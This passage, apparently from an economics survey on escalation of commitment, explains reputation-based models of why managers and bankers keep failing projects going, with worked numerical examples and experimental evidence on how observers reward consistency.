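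Firms could prevent the errors by promising to ignore switches when they set pay. Kanodia and colleagues doubt that any firm could keep such a promise for long, and say they know of no firm with binding contracts that tie promotion to a long record of decisions and results.

### Managers whose ability is already known

Reputation matters less when employers are already almost sure whether a manager is able. Kanodia and colleagues note that errors should disappear when employers are nearly certain either way. The table uses the same numbers as the example but varies the manager's starting reputation, assuming that everyone switches when they should.

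| Reputation at the start | After switching | After continuing | Wage lost by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 16.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 31.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 26.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 9.7 |

With J = 28, only the managers in the middle row make escalation errors. Managers whom everyone already considers excellent or hopeless have little reputation to lose by admitting a mistake. By the same reasoning, new managers would be more prone to this kind of escalation than managers whose long record has made their ability clear.

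### Why sunk costs can seem to matter

Nobody in the model cares about money already spent, but at the end of their paper Kanodia and colleagues suggest an extension in which managers behave as if they did. If a project has several stages, managers who discover a mistake later are more likely to be untalented, so switching late harms their reputation more. They have also spent more by then, so their reluctance to switch looks like concern about the money already spent.

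They do not work out the extension, but adding a stage to the example is easy. Among managers who miss the early signal, 80% of the able and 40% of the others now discover the truth at the second stage, and the rest discover it at the third. A manager who switches at the second stage has a reputation of 0.4, and one who switches at the third has a reputation of 0.1. If J is 28 at both stages, managers switch at the second stage, where switching costs them about 11 in wages, and persist at the third, where it would cost them about 41. An observer would see managers abandon projects when they had spent little and finish them when they had spent a lot.

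### When someone else bears the loss

In the first period of the model, the manager is self-employed and so bears the entire loss J. This is a demanding test of the reputation argument, since the manager persists anyway. The loss is also not an agency cost, because there is no employer to bear it.

An employee usually bears only a fraction of the loss. If a bonus scheme gives the manager a tenth of whatever the project gains or loses, switching brings the manager 2.8 instead of 28, and the manager never switches. At that share, the manager would switch only if J exceeded 250, but the project pays at most 100. A larger share would help, but in this example even a manager who owned the whole project would switch only 54% of the time.

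The firm could pay managers to switch. They already get a tenth of the gain, but they would need another 28.45 to make switching worthwhile whatever the others did. Once a mistake has happened, that is too expensive for the firm, whose nine-tenths of the gain is only 25.2. But if the firm offers the payment when it hires managers, before anyone knows who will miss the signal, it can recover the cost by lowering every salary by 5.69, since one manager in five will collect. Both sides then gain. The payment insures managers against having to admit a mistake, though a real firm would also risk people starting projects in order to be paid for abandoning them.

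Lambrecht and Myers (2007), in *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment*, model firms in declining industries and find that, without takeovers, managers always wait too long to close a firm that has too little debt. Golden parachutes, which compensate executives who lose their jobs, may lead managers to close the firm sooner.

### Selling a bad investment

*Why Hang on to Losers?* (Boot, 1992) applies the reputation argument to divestitures, which are sales of a business or other asset by a company. Everyone can see what managers buy and sell, but only the managers receive early signals about how the investments they started will pay off. Boot shows that managers who care about their reputations sell too little.

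When managers are reluctant to sell an investment they should sell, a bidder can take over the company, sell the investment and profit. The bidder did not make the original investment, so it can sell without admitting a mistake. In Lambrecht and Myers's model, takeovers by raiders lead to closure at the first-best point.

Boot finds that the threat of a takeover applies less widely than this suggests. Only managers whose assets are moderately specialised should find it credible. Comparing J with F suggests a possible reason. If any firm could use the asset, J is large and the managers will sell it without being threatened. If nobody else has a use for it, J is small or negative, and a bidder would gain little by selling it. If the asset is moderately specialised, a sale may be worth enough to attract a bidder but not enough to make up for the managers' loss of reputation.

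A change of chief executive should have a similar effect, since the newcomer has no stake in the predecessor's choices. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firms Investment Decisions*, found that companies were more likely to sell a recent acquisition at a loss when their management changed. *CEO Investment Cycles* likewise describes new chief executives getting rid of poor assets that their predecessors would not give up. In Weisbach's data the increase was about the same whether the old chief executive had resigned or had apparently retired at 65, so dismissals for bad acquisitions probably don't fully explain it. But newcomers also have less need to justify the purchase to themselves and may gain less from keeping the business. Weisbach concludes only that the results fit a variety of agency theories.

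## Why the reluctance to stop grows as a project goes on

In the model of Kanodia and colleagues, a manager discovers the mistake at one fixed point and decides once whether to continue. But most projects produce news for months or years. Halac and Kremer found that when this news comes as failures, managers become less willing to admit one the longer the project has been running.

### The date after which failures stay hidden

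Their main application is bank lending. A bank learns mostly from bad news, because a borrower's default is much more informative than continued payment.

In the model, a project earns x a year. A bad project also has failures at random times, λ a year on average, and each costs 1. Good projects never fail. Only the manager sees the failures, while outsiders see only whether the project is still running. Besides the project's earnings, the manager gets μR a year from reputation, where μ is the probability outsiders assign to the project being good and R is what a perfect reputation is worth.

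Halac and Kremer illustrate the model with x = 0.75, λ = 1.8, R = 1.2 and a starting probability of 0.6. With these values, a good project earns 0.75 a year and a bad one loses 1.05. The first-best policy is to stop at the first failure.

Suppose managers did stop there. Outsiders would know that any project still running had not failed, and would raise their estimate from 0.6 at the start to 0.79 after six months and 0.90 after a year. Stopping would reveal a failure and cut the estimate to zero whatever the date, so the drop would grow every month.

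After a failure, a manager who stops gets nothing more. One who continues gets

x − λ + μR

a year. At the start this is −1.05 + 0.72, which is clearly negative. After a year it is −1.05 + 1.08, so the manager would rather hide the failure. The two options are equally good when μ = (λ − x)/R = 0.875. To get there, the odds that the project is good must rise from 1.5 to 1 to 7 to 1, which takes 0.86 years, or a little over ten months. Halac and Kremer call this date t*. Managers who fail before t* stop at once, and managers who fail after it carry on.

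After t*, no manager stops, so outsiders learn nothing more from seeing a project continue, and their estimate stays at 0.875. A manager who fails after t* is then indifferent between stopping and continuing. But if some did stop, the remaining projects would look better and the other managers would prefer to continue, so in equilibrium none stops. The discount rate does not affect t*, because a yearly payoff of zero is worth zero however patient the manager is.

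About 21% of bad projects have their first failure after t*, and their managers never stop them. Since 40% of projects are bad, that is 8.6% of all projects. Outsiders know that one in eight of the projects still running is bad and that more of these will have failed as time passes, but they can't tell which projects are bad or which have failed. Halac and Kremer compare this to the build-up to a banking crisis.

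The date depends heavily on R. Managers would always stop at the first failure if R were 1.05 or less, and would never stop if it were 1.75 or more. These cutoffs assume that the manager bears all of the project's losses. A manager who bore only a tenth of them would lose about 0.1 a year by continuing a bad project and gain at least 0.72 in reputation, and so would hide failures from the first day.

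This result seems to contradict the previous section, where managers with excellent reputations had little reason to hide a mistake. The two models differ in what stopping reveals. In Kanodia and colleagues' model, an able manager can still choose the wrong project, so a long record gives some protection. In Halac and Kremer's model, reputation depends on the project itself, and stopping proves that the project is bad no matter how good it looked before.

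### Better prospects can hide more failures

If the starting probability is 0.7 instead of 0.6, fewer projects are bad, but managers hide more of them. The table uses the same values as before, and the last column uses Halac and Kremer's discount rate of r = 1.

| Probability of a good project at the start | t* in years | Bad projects, share of all | Hidden failures, share of all | Expected loss from hiding |
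|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 40% | 8.6% | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 30% | 10.0% | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 20% | 11.4% | 0.057 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 0.068 |

Managers start hiding failures when seven good projects are still running for every bad one, so that outsiders put the probability that a project is good at 0.875. Every good project lasts that long, so if the starting probability is below 0.875, the number of hidden bad projects is a seventh of the number of good ones and rises with it. With more good projects, outsiders reach 0.875 sooner, and fewer bad projects have failed by then. If the starting probability is above 0.875, managers hide every failure, and the number of hidden failures falls as the number of bad projects falls.

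Better prospects still raise the project's expected value, even though the loss from hiding grows. When prospects improve from 0.6 to 0.7, expected value rises from 0.275 to 0.376.

Halac and Kremer conclude that bankers will roll over more bad loans in good times, when everyone expects borrowers to be sound. They cite studies finding that Japanese banks in the 1990s kept lending to badly impaired borrowers to avoid showing losses. Credit booms have often come before financial crises, which fits the model. But Halac and Kremer acknowledge that banks may also lower their lending standards in a boom, and the timing of crises alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

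### Waiting for a success

Halac and Kremer suggest start-ups as an example of good-news learning, in which only the manager sees the successes. In this case too, a manager who cares about reputation continues past the efficient cutoff.

This manager's stopping date is random, unlike in the bad-news case. If every manager without a success quit after exactly nine months, outsiders would conclude that anyone still working the next day had succeeded, so every manager would gain by staying one more day. Managers must therefore quit at dates spread out over time, so that the reputation of those who remain rises gradually.

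In Halac and Kremer's example, a project costs 0.8 a year and is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project produces an average of six successes a year, each worth 1. With r = 1, the firm should stop after about seven and a half months without a success. If R is 0.9, all managers continue until just after nine months and then begin to quit at random. About one in eight bad projects is never stopped.

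Better prospects have a less clear effect on the loss from delay. Managers without a success quit more slowly, but the efficient stopping date is also later. More of the good projects have therefore succeeded by that date, and any wasteful work happens later. Halac and Kremer show that for some parameter values the loss falls as prospects improve.

### When a public rating makes things worse

Halac and Kremer show that under bad-news learning, public information about projects can fail to help, even though managers could hide nothing if outsiders knew everything.

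Suppose the starting probability is 0.7 and, before the project begins, a regulator publishes a rough rating that is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.8 or lower it to 0.6. Either way, the first best is still to start the project and stop at the first failure, so the rating doesn't improve any decision, but it does change when managers begin hiding failures. Without the rating, they begin after about seven months. They begin before the end of the fourth month if the rating is good, and wait until the eleventh if it is bad.

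On average, managers still hide failures in 10% of projects. But more of those projects now have good ratings, and their losses start earlier. The expected loss rises from 0.037 to 0.041, an increase of only about 1% of the project's value. A perfect rating would remove the loss and raise the project's value from 0.376 to 0.525, because nobody would start a bad project.

Under good-news learning, a rough rating helps managers decide how long to wait. In the start-up example, the firm should give up after about seven and a half months if the starting probability is 0.5, but after nearly ten if it is 0.75. Halac and Kremer prove that this benefit outweighs the harm from any extra delay, at least when the concern for reputation is intermediate.

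They apply the bad-news result to bank stress tests, whose results US regulators publish bank by bank. This is more a warning than an argument against publishing, because the result concerns a single signal, released at the start, that is too weak to change whether the project should go ahead. A test that reveals failures while the project is running would have a different effect, because it would make those failures harder to hide.

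### Holding out to look able

Halac and Kremer assume that outsiders never think worse of a manager for continuing, which is reasonable in their model because all managers learn at the same speed. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020), in *Reputation Concerns in Risky Experimentation*, consider managers who differ in ability and know their own ability. Able managers succeed sooner with a good project, so they also realise sooner that a project is bad.

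Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good project brings success at a rate of two a year for an able manager and one a year for a weaker one. At the start, the able manager is twice as likely to succeed in the next month. After eighteen months without success, the able manager should think the project has only a 5% chance of being good, while the weaker one should still give it 18%, which makes the weaker manager about twice as likely to succeed in the next month. Their chances are equal after about ten and a half months without success, so persistence is a sign of ability before then and of weakness afterwards.

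Chen and colleagues show that if reputation matters enough for a manager's next job, able managers all quit on exactly that date. Outsiders would take anyone who quit earlier or later for a weaker manager. Some or all of the weaker managers also quit on that date, and those who should have left earlier continue at a loss until then. The date depends only on the chances of success, so making the project more expensive would not change it, as long as managers still wanted to quit at the same time.

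Reputation can also matter after a success, for example when a start-up has a working prototype and needs investors. In that case, weaker managers may drop out gradually, because each departure improves the reputation of those who stay. The departures stop just before the able managers leave, because the remaining weaker managers wait to leave with them.

In this model everyone can see whether a project has succeeded, so managers have no results to hide. They can still delay stopping to hide how able they are. Stronger concern for reputation doesn't always lengthen the delay, because able managers may quit too early and the common quitting date limits how long anyone continues.

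### Quitting with the crowd

Managers can also limit the damage to their reputations by stopping when many others do. *Investment busts, reputation, and the temptation to blend in with the crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2014) models an industry in which each manager privately knows how much the project would pay if it succeeded. In ordinary times, managers with better projects hold on longer, so quitting reveals that a manager's project was not among the best. But when a shock forces some projects to close however good they are, outsiders can't tell which managers had to stop and which chose to.

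In a simplified version, suppose only weak managers quit in ordinary times, so anyone who quits has a reputation of zero. A shock then forces out 20 managers, 10 of them able. If another 20 weak managers quit at the same time, everyone who quits has a reputation of 10/40, or 0.25. That reputation falls as more weak managers join them, and with 80 instead of 20 it is only 0.1.

Grenadier and colleagues calculate that, for plausible parameter values, a shock that forces 1% of projects to close can lead managers to abandon 10% of them. Managers who expect such a shock delay quitting in the hope that it will come soon, and better managers delay further to distinguish themselves. As a result, the industry fills up with what Grenadier and colleagues call "living dead" projects. A shock can therefore make the industry more efficient by ending projects that should have closed long before, although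 some managers will close sound projects too.

In 1994 the economist Raghuram Rajan proposed a related explanation for banks. In his model, as Grenadier and colleagues describe it, the managers of two banks care about their reputations, but reputation matters less when the whole economy is doing badly. They therefore hide bad loans in normal times and admit them together in bad times. Rajan pointed to banks in New England, which seem to have understated their loan losses during much of 1988 and 1989 and then reported them in clusters when bad news hit the region. Some clustering would occur even if every banker were honest, because bad news also makes more loans go bad. The apparent understatement beforehand is therefore better evidence for his explanation than the clustering is.

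Rajan's bad times affect all banks alike, whereas Grenadier and colleagues' shock can be good for the industry as a whole. They give the example of solar panels. The price of polysilicon, the main raw material in many panels, fell from a high of $475 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $40 in 2011. That helped firms that used a lot of it and ruined many, such as Solyndra, that had bet on other materials. Outsiders could not easily tell which of the failed firms would have survived at the old price. The example shows that managers could have used the price fall as cover for their own failures, but not that any did.

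### If the truth comes out

In their main model, Halac and Kremer assume that outsiders never learn about a hidden failure. They note that the results would be similar if failures sometimes became public, except that managers would eventually have to stop.

The chance of exposure does not deter managers much by itself, because a manager who is found out ends up with the same zero reputation as one who confessed, only later. A penalty for hiding failures makes exposure a stronger deterrent. In the bad-news example, suppose hidden failures come to light at a rate of one every two years, and the manager then loses an extra 0.4, equal to four months of a perfect reputation. The threat reduces the manager's expected payoff by 0.2 a year, bringing the total loss from continuing a bad project to 1.25 a year. This is more than the 1.2 a year that a perfect reputation is worth, so managers would stop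 at the first failure.

Some managers can get out of a failing project before others learn that it is failing. Hu and Varas (2021), in *A Theory of Zombie Lending*, model a bank that knows more about a borrower than other investors do. The longer the bank keeps lending, the better the borrower looks to those investors. Once the borrower's reputation is good enough, the bank rolls over the loan even after bad news, because other investors will soon lend to the borrower and the bank will be repaid. The bank hides the failure to recover its money rather than to protect its own reputation. *Do zombies rise when interest rates fall* (2025) reports supporting evidence from a 2023 study by Won of listed US firms between 1993 and 2021, which found that banks gave failing firms generous terms and then shifted their exposure to non-bank investors.

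*Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) extends Kanodia and colleagues' model so that the project's result becomes public, but only after the chief executive has had a chance to change jobs. In this version, an executive who continues a failing project and leaves in time keeps a better reputation than one who stops it. In data on more than 3,000 US firms from 1992 to 2018, poor results relative to the industry and newly discontinued operations tended to come after chief executives' unplanned departures, not before. Chulkov and Barron found no significant link for planned successions or departures due to illness.

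This result is consistent with executives leaving before their projects' problems become known, but Chulkov and Barron recognise that boards may have dismissed some of them after privately discovering the problems. The result also does not fit easily with Weisbach's finding that sales of bad acquisitions rose about as much after apparent retirements as after resignations.

### Pauses, and payments for stopping

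Halac and Kremer also assume that stopping is final, though they say this makes no difference given how they solve the model. A manager who has stopped has already revealed a failure, so restarting would mean running a project that everyone knows is bad. The assumption matters more if firms also suspend projects for reasons other than failure. Suppose a routine inspection suspends eight projects, seven of them good, and three managers with hidden failures suspend theirs at the same time. If outsiders can't tell them apart, all eleven have a reputation of 7/11, or 0.64. The three managers then lose much less reputation by suspending than they would by admitting a failure, but only until the other eight projects restart.

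Another way to make managers less reluctant to stop is to pay them when they do. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) studies payments after failure as insurance against career damage, in a model with a single decision. In Halac and Kremer's bad-news example, a manager could gain at most 1.2 − 1.05 = 0.15 a year by hiding a failure, which is worth 0.15 today at their discount rate. A one-off payment of that size would be enough for managers to stop at the first failure, and each hidden failure it prevented would save 1.05. But if the manager bore only a tenth of the losses, the payment might have to be as high as 1.095, more than the 0.945 that the owners would save.

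These results depend on reputation. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, models a firm that hires a scientist who has no career concerns and who alone can see the findings. When the findings are bad news, Li identifies conditions under which a simple contract with bonuses for success is the best the firm can offer. Under this contract, the firm stops the project after bad news, and the scientist has no reason to misreport it.

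## Reputation for consistency and for knowing one's own mind

In the models so far, stopping a project embarrasses a manager because it reveals that he or she recognized the right project late or that the project has failed. Managers may also hesitate to change course because people admire consistency. An investor may think a steady manager is well informed, since someone who knew the answer at the start would not need to revise it. A supplier may think the same manager is reliable, and care little whether the plan is the best one as long as it doesn't change.

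### Looking well informed

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. More able managers are defined as those who receive less noisy signals about the project's profitability. Managers know their own ability, but observers infer it from how much investment changes from one period to the next.

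In a simplified version, suppose a firm is planning a factory and demand for its product is equally likely to be high or low. The best size for the factory is 100 times the probability of high demand, so the plan starts at 50. Each manager gets one signal about demand this year and another next year, and can redraw the plan for free after each. The signals are right 90% of the time for able managers and 60% of the time for weak ones. The table gives the best size for managers whose first signal is favourable.

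| Manager | After the first signal | After a second favourable signal | After an unfavourable second signal | Chance that the second signal is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 90 | 99 | 50 | 18% |
| Weak | 60 | 69 | 50 | 48% |

In the first year, a big change signals good information, so a manager who raises the plan to 90 looks able and one who raises it to 60 looks weak. Weak managers who care enough about their reputations will therefore also raise it to 90. Able managers may then go even higher, to a size that weak managers don't find worth copying. In Prendergast and Stole's model, every manager exaggerates at first.

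Now suppose 100 able and 100 weak managers have all planned for 90. The next year, 18 of the able and 48 of the weak get an unfavourable signal and should go back to 50. If they all do, their reputation is 18/66, or 0.27. Suppose the other weak managers copy the able ones again and go up to 99. Everyone at 99 then has a reputation of 82/134, or 0.61. If the future wage is again 100 times reputation, a manager who goes back to 50 earns 34 less. A manager who bears little of the firm's loss will therefore ignore the bad news.

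The same concern for reputation makes managers overreact in the first year and underreact in the second. A new manager has no stake in the estimate the project started with, so a large change from it reflects only on the quality of the new information. In the second year, a large change suggests that the manager's own earlier information was poor.

### Why sunk costs play no part

The firm in this example has not spent anything, and changing the plan is free, so managers are reluctant to change it only because of what a change would reveal. A manager who cut the plan to 10 after an unfavourable signal would be just as reluctant to raise it to 50 after a favourable one. A dislike of wasting past spending would not explain this, because it gives no reason to keep a factory small. Researchers could therefore separate the two explanations by studying managers who have cut a budget and then received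 good news.

Prendergast and Stole note that their results come only from observers learning about competence, and do not depend on pay rising more or less steeply as reputation improves. They relate the results to psychologists' work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new facts clash with what they have already done. To an outsider, a manager protecting a reputation and one avoiding that discomfort would both seem to be ignoring bad news.

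Unlike the models in the two previous sections, Prendergast and Stole's gives a new manager a reason to change too much. In Kanodia and colleagues' model, a newcomer has no late discovery to hide and so can switch when switching is right. In Halac and Kremer's, stopping reveals that the project is bad, so a newcomer whose reputation depended on the same project would hide failures too. Weisbach's finding that companies sell more of their recent acquisitions at a loss after a change of management fits Prendergast and Stole's model, but the model implies that some of those businesses were worth keeping. Staw recommended putting someone else in charge of the money after bad results, but in Prendergast and Stole's model that person might cut too much.

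The evidence that newcomers overreact to look able is indirect. Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that around the peak of the technology bubble, mutual funds run by younger managers held more technology stocks, relative to their style benchmarks, than funds run by older managers. The younger managers, unlike the older ones, also chased trends. But they were testing whether inexperience contributes to bubbles, and inexperienced managers might chase trends even if nobody were judging them.

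Observers seem to treat consistency as a sign of skill. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, Falk and Zimmermann (2017) ran a principal-agent experiment in which consistency was associated with skill. Principals valued consistency, which led agents to act consistently. In an earlier version, *Preferences for consistency* (2011), they report that people expect others to value consistency, and that early commitment plays a crucial role in the preference for it.

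### When changing one's mind is a sign of ability

A change of mind does not always look bad. In Wei Li's *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (2005), an adviser gives an early report and a final one before the truth comes out. Able advisers start with better information, and if their information also improves faster, weak advisers can be the more consistent ones.

Suppose weak advisers' early information is worthless, so 50 out of 100 later get a signal that contradicts their first report. The same happens to 26 out of 100 able advisers. If everyone reported honestly, a change of mind would suggest weakness. But suppose 30 of the 50 weak advisers with contradictory signals stand by their first report. The advisers who change their minds are now 26 able and 20 weak ones, and they have a reputation of 0.57, while all those who stand by their first report have a reputation of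 0.48.

Weak advisers may still stick to their early report because the truth will later be known. In Li's model, advisers who are right both times earn the most afterwards and those who are wrong both times earn the least. Repeating the early report is a gamble on being right twice. Weak advisers have less to lose by it, because their later information is not much better than their earlier information. The gamble is most attractive when pay rises steeply at the top, which happens when the client's decision depends heavily on the adviser's ability. Li suggests wars, major economic reforms and high-stakes finance as examples. When the client would make the same decision whatever the adviser's ability, consistency is still the better sign of ability.

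A client could ask for a single report at the end, so that the adviser has no earlier position to defend. But the client would lose the early information, and asking for both reports at the end wouldn't recover it, because the adviser would give the latest view twice. Li finds that a single report is better when advisers are very unlikely to be skilled, or when the weak ones improve faster than the skilled ones. Two reports over time are better when the client's decision is very sensitive to the reports' accuracy, even though some advisers will distort the second.

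### Looking reliable

Staw treated norms for consistency as a cause of commitment separate from the wish to justify an earlier decision. People who hold these norms believe that acting consistently makes someone a better leader. Staw and Jerry Ross tested this in 1980 by asking people to rate administrators who either stuck to one course of action or kept changing course until they got good results. Staw reported the following year that administrators who were consistent and eventually succeeded got the highest ratings, which he called a "hero effect".

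The raters knew the outcome, which a manager cannot know when deciding whether to continue. If a project has a 0.3 chance of success, a manager who persists will earn the top rating three times in ten. That rating went to managers who persisted and succeeded, so it does not show that observers also reward those who persist and fail.

Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, avoided this problem by leaving out the result. They gave 429 American adults a story like Arkes and Blumer's, in which a competitor beats a company to market with a better product. Half read that the chief executive finished the company's own product anyway, and half that the executive abandoned it. The executive who finished the product got higher ratings for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35), and both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference for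 ability was 0.18 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

In this explanation the bad news is public, so the executive has no mistake to hide. A reputation for reliability can therefore explain cases that the model of late discovery cannot, such as the manager who would not switch to cheaper equipment.

The second experiment used real money. Each of 602 participants was told what another person had chosen in the same story and then decided how much of a small bonus to send that person. The amount sent would triple, and the other person could send some of it back. Participants sent 60% of their bonus to people who had finished the product and 47% to people who had stopped, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. The other person was fictitious, and Dorison and colleagues had set the choice at random, so the choice itself caused the difference.

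The third experiment tested whether people who persist deserve this trust. The 1,589 participants chose themselves whether to finish the product, then decided what share of the tripled money to return. Those who finished returned 35% on average, and those who stopped returned 31%. Because the money triples, each cent sent to someone who finished would bring back about 1.05 cents, and each cent sent to someone who stopped about 0.93. But the difference was only 0.19 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen participant who finished would return more than one who stopped only about 55% of the time.

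Dorison and colleagues excluded 43% of the people they recruited for this experiment, mostly for failing comprehension checks. They report that including these people did not qualitatively change the results.

They also told some participants that the person sending the money would see their choice about the product, and told others that it would stay private. This made no detectable difference to how many persisted. The estimated odds of persisting were 5% higher in public, with a margin of error from 16% lower to 32% higher. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have internalised how others judge them, and so act the same way when no one is watching. If so, a motive that began with reputation would be hard to distinguish from self-justification. A few cents may also be too little for being watched to affect people's choices. In a 1979 simulation by Frederick Fox and Staw, business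 students playing administrators escalated most when their jobs were insecure and their policy faced severe resistance.

Observers seem to reward people for following through on an investment, rather than simply for investing boldly. Across three domains, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who persisted after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. When there had been no prior investment, observers preferred people who declined to invest. Persisting clearly improved perceived competence, an effect that was weak in the first experiment by Dorison and colleagues, so reliability and competence may be less separate in observers' minds than in the theory.

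### When observers are right to trust persistence

Persistence is evidence of reliability if reliable managers are more likely than others to persist. Suppose half of managers are reliable, and 60% of the reliable ones and 40% of the rest finish a project after bad news. A manager's reputation, meaning the probability that the manager is reliable given that choice, is then 0.6 for those who finish and 0.4 for those who stop. Observers are right to trust the first group more, even if each finished project costs the firm 10.

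If unreliable managers start finishing 60% of their projects too, persistence no longer distinguishes them from reliable managers, but the firm still loses 10 on each project. Persistence stays informative only if it is too expensive for unreliable managers to copy. A manager who bears a tenth of the loss pays only 1, and participants in the trust experiments paid nothing because the product was imaginary. Participants persisted about as often in private, which suggests that few were faking for the other player's benefit, but the experiments do not show how managers would behave with a promotion at stake.

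Observers who rightly trust someone in one respect can also be wrong to trust them in another. People who return a slightly larger share of a few cents are not necessarily better at choosing products. In the first trust experiment, participants also rated the executive who finished the product as funnier, by 0.29 standard deviations. The effects on integrity and benevolence were not significantly larger, so part of the result may be a general good impression. A board that leaves a manager in charge of investment because he or she never gives up may also be extending its trust too far.

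### Plans that others rely on

Dorison and colleagues got their hypothesis from executives they taught, who insisted that abandoning commitments does political damage that standard models leave out, especially in diplomacy. The executives' objection makes sense when other people have to plan around a decision.

Suppose a supplier can spend 12 on special tools for a firm's new design, and will earn 20 from them if the firm keeps the design. With the tools, the supplier can deliver the first batch early, which is worth 10 to the firm. If the firm is known to change designs whenever it sees a small advantage, which happens half the time, the supplier expects to lose 2 and won't buy the tools. If the firm is known to change only one time in ten, the supplier expects to gain 6 and will buy them. If each change the firm forgoes would have gained it 3, being steadier costs it 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average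 and gets it the early delivery worth 10. People may rely in the same way on a product schedule, a treaty or an AI firm's public safety pledge.

But if each forgone change would have gained the firm 28, being steady would cost it 11.2, more than the early delivery is worth. The firm could do better by changing the design and paying the supplier the 20 that the supplier would have earned. The firm would still gain 8, and suppliers could safely rely on it. It would not pay 20 for a gain of 3, so it would no longer change the design for small advantages. The firm's past spending is therefore irrelevant to the argument for stability, which depends on what other people stand to lose from now on.

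IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) presents another version of the argument, by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie. They suggest that people's preferences are often incomplete, meaning that someone may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. The person still has to choose, and sticking with the choice afterwards is a rational way to stay consistent and replace uncertainty with stability. Someone who reopened the question every month could pay for many changes without getting anything better.

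This is a good reason not to reopen a close decision, but it does not justify an escalation error. The article's examples do little to justify one either. Tu Youyou went through some 2,000 traditional recipes before finding a compound that worked against malaria, and Apple reused the graphical interface of its failed Lisa computer in the Macintosh. The first is a long search that succeeded, and the second shows that a failed product can leave something useful behind. Both are also famous because they ended well. The article acknowledges that the difficulty is distinguishing projects like the Lisa from projects like Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding as evidence mounted that it would never be profitable.

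### Explaining a change of mind

Managers can sometimes change course without looking badly informed if they can show that circumstances changed. In the factory example, 66 managers went back to 50 because their second signal contradicted their first. Suppose a new law leads another 20 able and 20 weak managers to do the same. If observers can't tell these 40 from the 66, all 106 have a reputation of 0.36. If the 40 can prove that they switched because of the law, their reputation returns to 0.5, where it started. It would rise above 0.5 only if able managers were more likely than weak ones to notice the need for a change or to act on it, as in Li's model.

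Li's argument is theoretical, and the trust experiments do not test it. Dorison and colleagues varied the executive's decision but not how the executive explained it, so their results cannot establish whether a good explanation would have closed the gap between 47% and 60%. Umphres's results do show that observers can approve of turning down a bad investment, at least when nobody has yet put money into it.

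## Private benefits, and funders who cannot refuse more money

Private benefits such as higher pay, a larger staff, status or interesting work can lead managers to keep a failing project alive, even if nobody ever judges them by it.

After the disappointing test, stopping saves the firm 10. A manager who owns 2% of the shares gains only 0.2 from stopping, and so will continue if the private benefits of doing so exceed 0.2. The manager in the first section, who put a value of 3 on keeping the team together and avoiding the board, would need to own 30% of the firm to make stopping worthwhile. Jensen and Meckling traced this kind of loss to the sale of shares to outsiders, which leaves managers with all of their private benefits but only part of the cost.

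The firm would lose more than the manager would gain, so both would be better off if the firm paid the manager 5 to stop. But a board that had seen the test could refuse the last 40. Private benefits therefore cause escalation only if the manager hides the result or the board cannot or will not refuse.

### Managers with cash to spend

A manager who already controls the money does not have to persuade anyone to fund a project. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. The owners want the firm to pay this money out, but managers often prefer to spend it because a bigger firm gives them more power and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms also reward middle managers mainly through promotion, which requires new positions.

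Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, then consumption fell, leaving the industry with too much capacity when it had the most cash. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring, although estimates of the industry's return ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought companies in businesses they knew little about, as Exxon did when it bought the office equipment maker Vydec.

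Low returns alone don't show that managers knew they were wasting money, since they may have expected oil prices to keep rising. Jensen himself attributed some of the failed acquisitions to bad luck. Share prices are better evidence because they reflect what investors believed at the time. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration and development, and to rise when they announced less, while other industrial firms' shares did the opposite. Investors apparently thought the oil companies were overspending, but they would have reacted the same way whether the managers were selfish or overconfident.

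Jensen's remedy was debt. Managers can promise to pay out future cash by raising the dividend, but they can cut it later. If they instead borrow and give the proceeds to shareholders, lenders can take the firm to court when it misses a payment. A manager who wants another 40 must then ask outsiders for it.

Debt also makes it harder to fund good projects. In the running example, a debt that left the firm unable to raise the last 40 would save it 10 after a disappointing test result and cost it 30 after an encouraging one. The two results are equally likely, so the firm would lose 10 on average. Jensen therefore recommended debt mainly for firms with plenty of cash and few good uses for it. He thought it mattered less for fast-growing firms, which regularly have to raise money from investors anyway. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, notes that Jensen later described firms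 in declining markets as especially vulnerable.

Jensen also observed that cutting back threatens the careers of people working on the cancelled projects, so firms often don't do it until a crisis, such as the threat of a takeover, forces them to. Shareholders gained between 20% and 35% of the company's market value at Phillips and Unocal, which restructured under that threat, and at Arco, which did so voluntarily. Some of that gain may have come from tax savings, since companies can deduct interest.

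### Gambling with someone else's money

Debt can also make persistence more attractive. Suppose the firm's only remaining asset is the 40 it needs to finish the project, and it owes lenders 40. If it stops after the disappointing test, the lenders get their 40 and the owners get nothing. If it finishes, the project has a 0.3 chance of paying 100, which would leave the owners 60 after the firm repays the debt. The owners' expected gain is 18, and the lenders' expected loss is 28. Together they lose 10, as before, but a manager who acts for the owners will finish the project.

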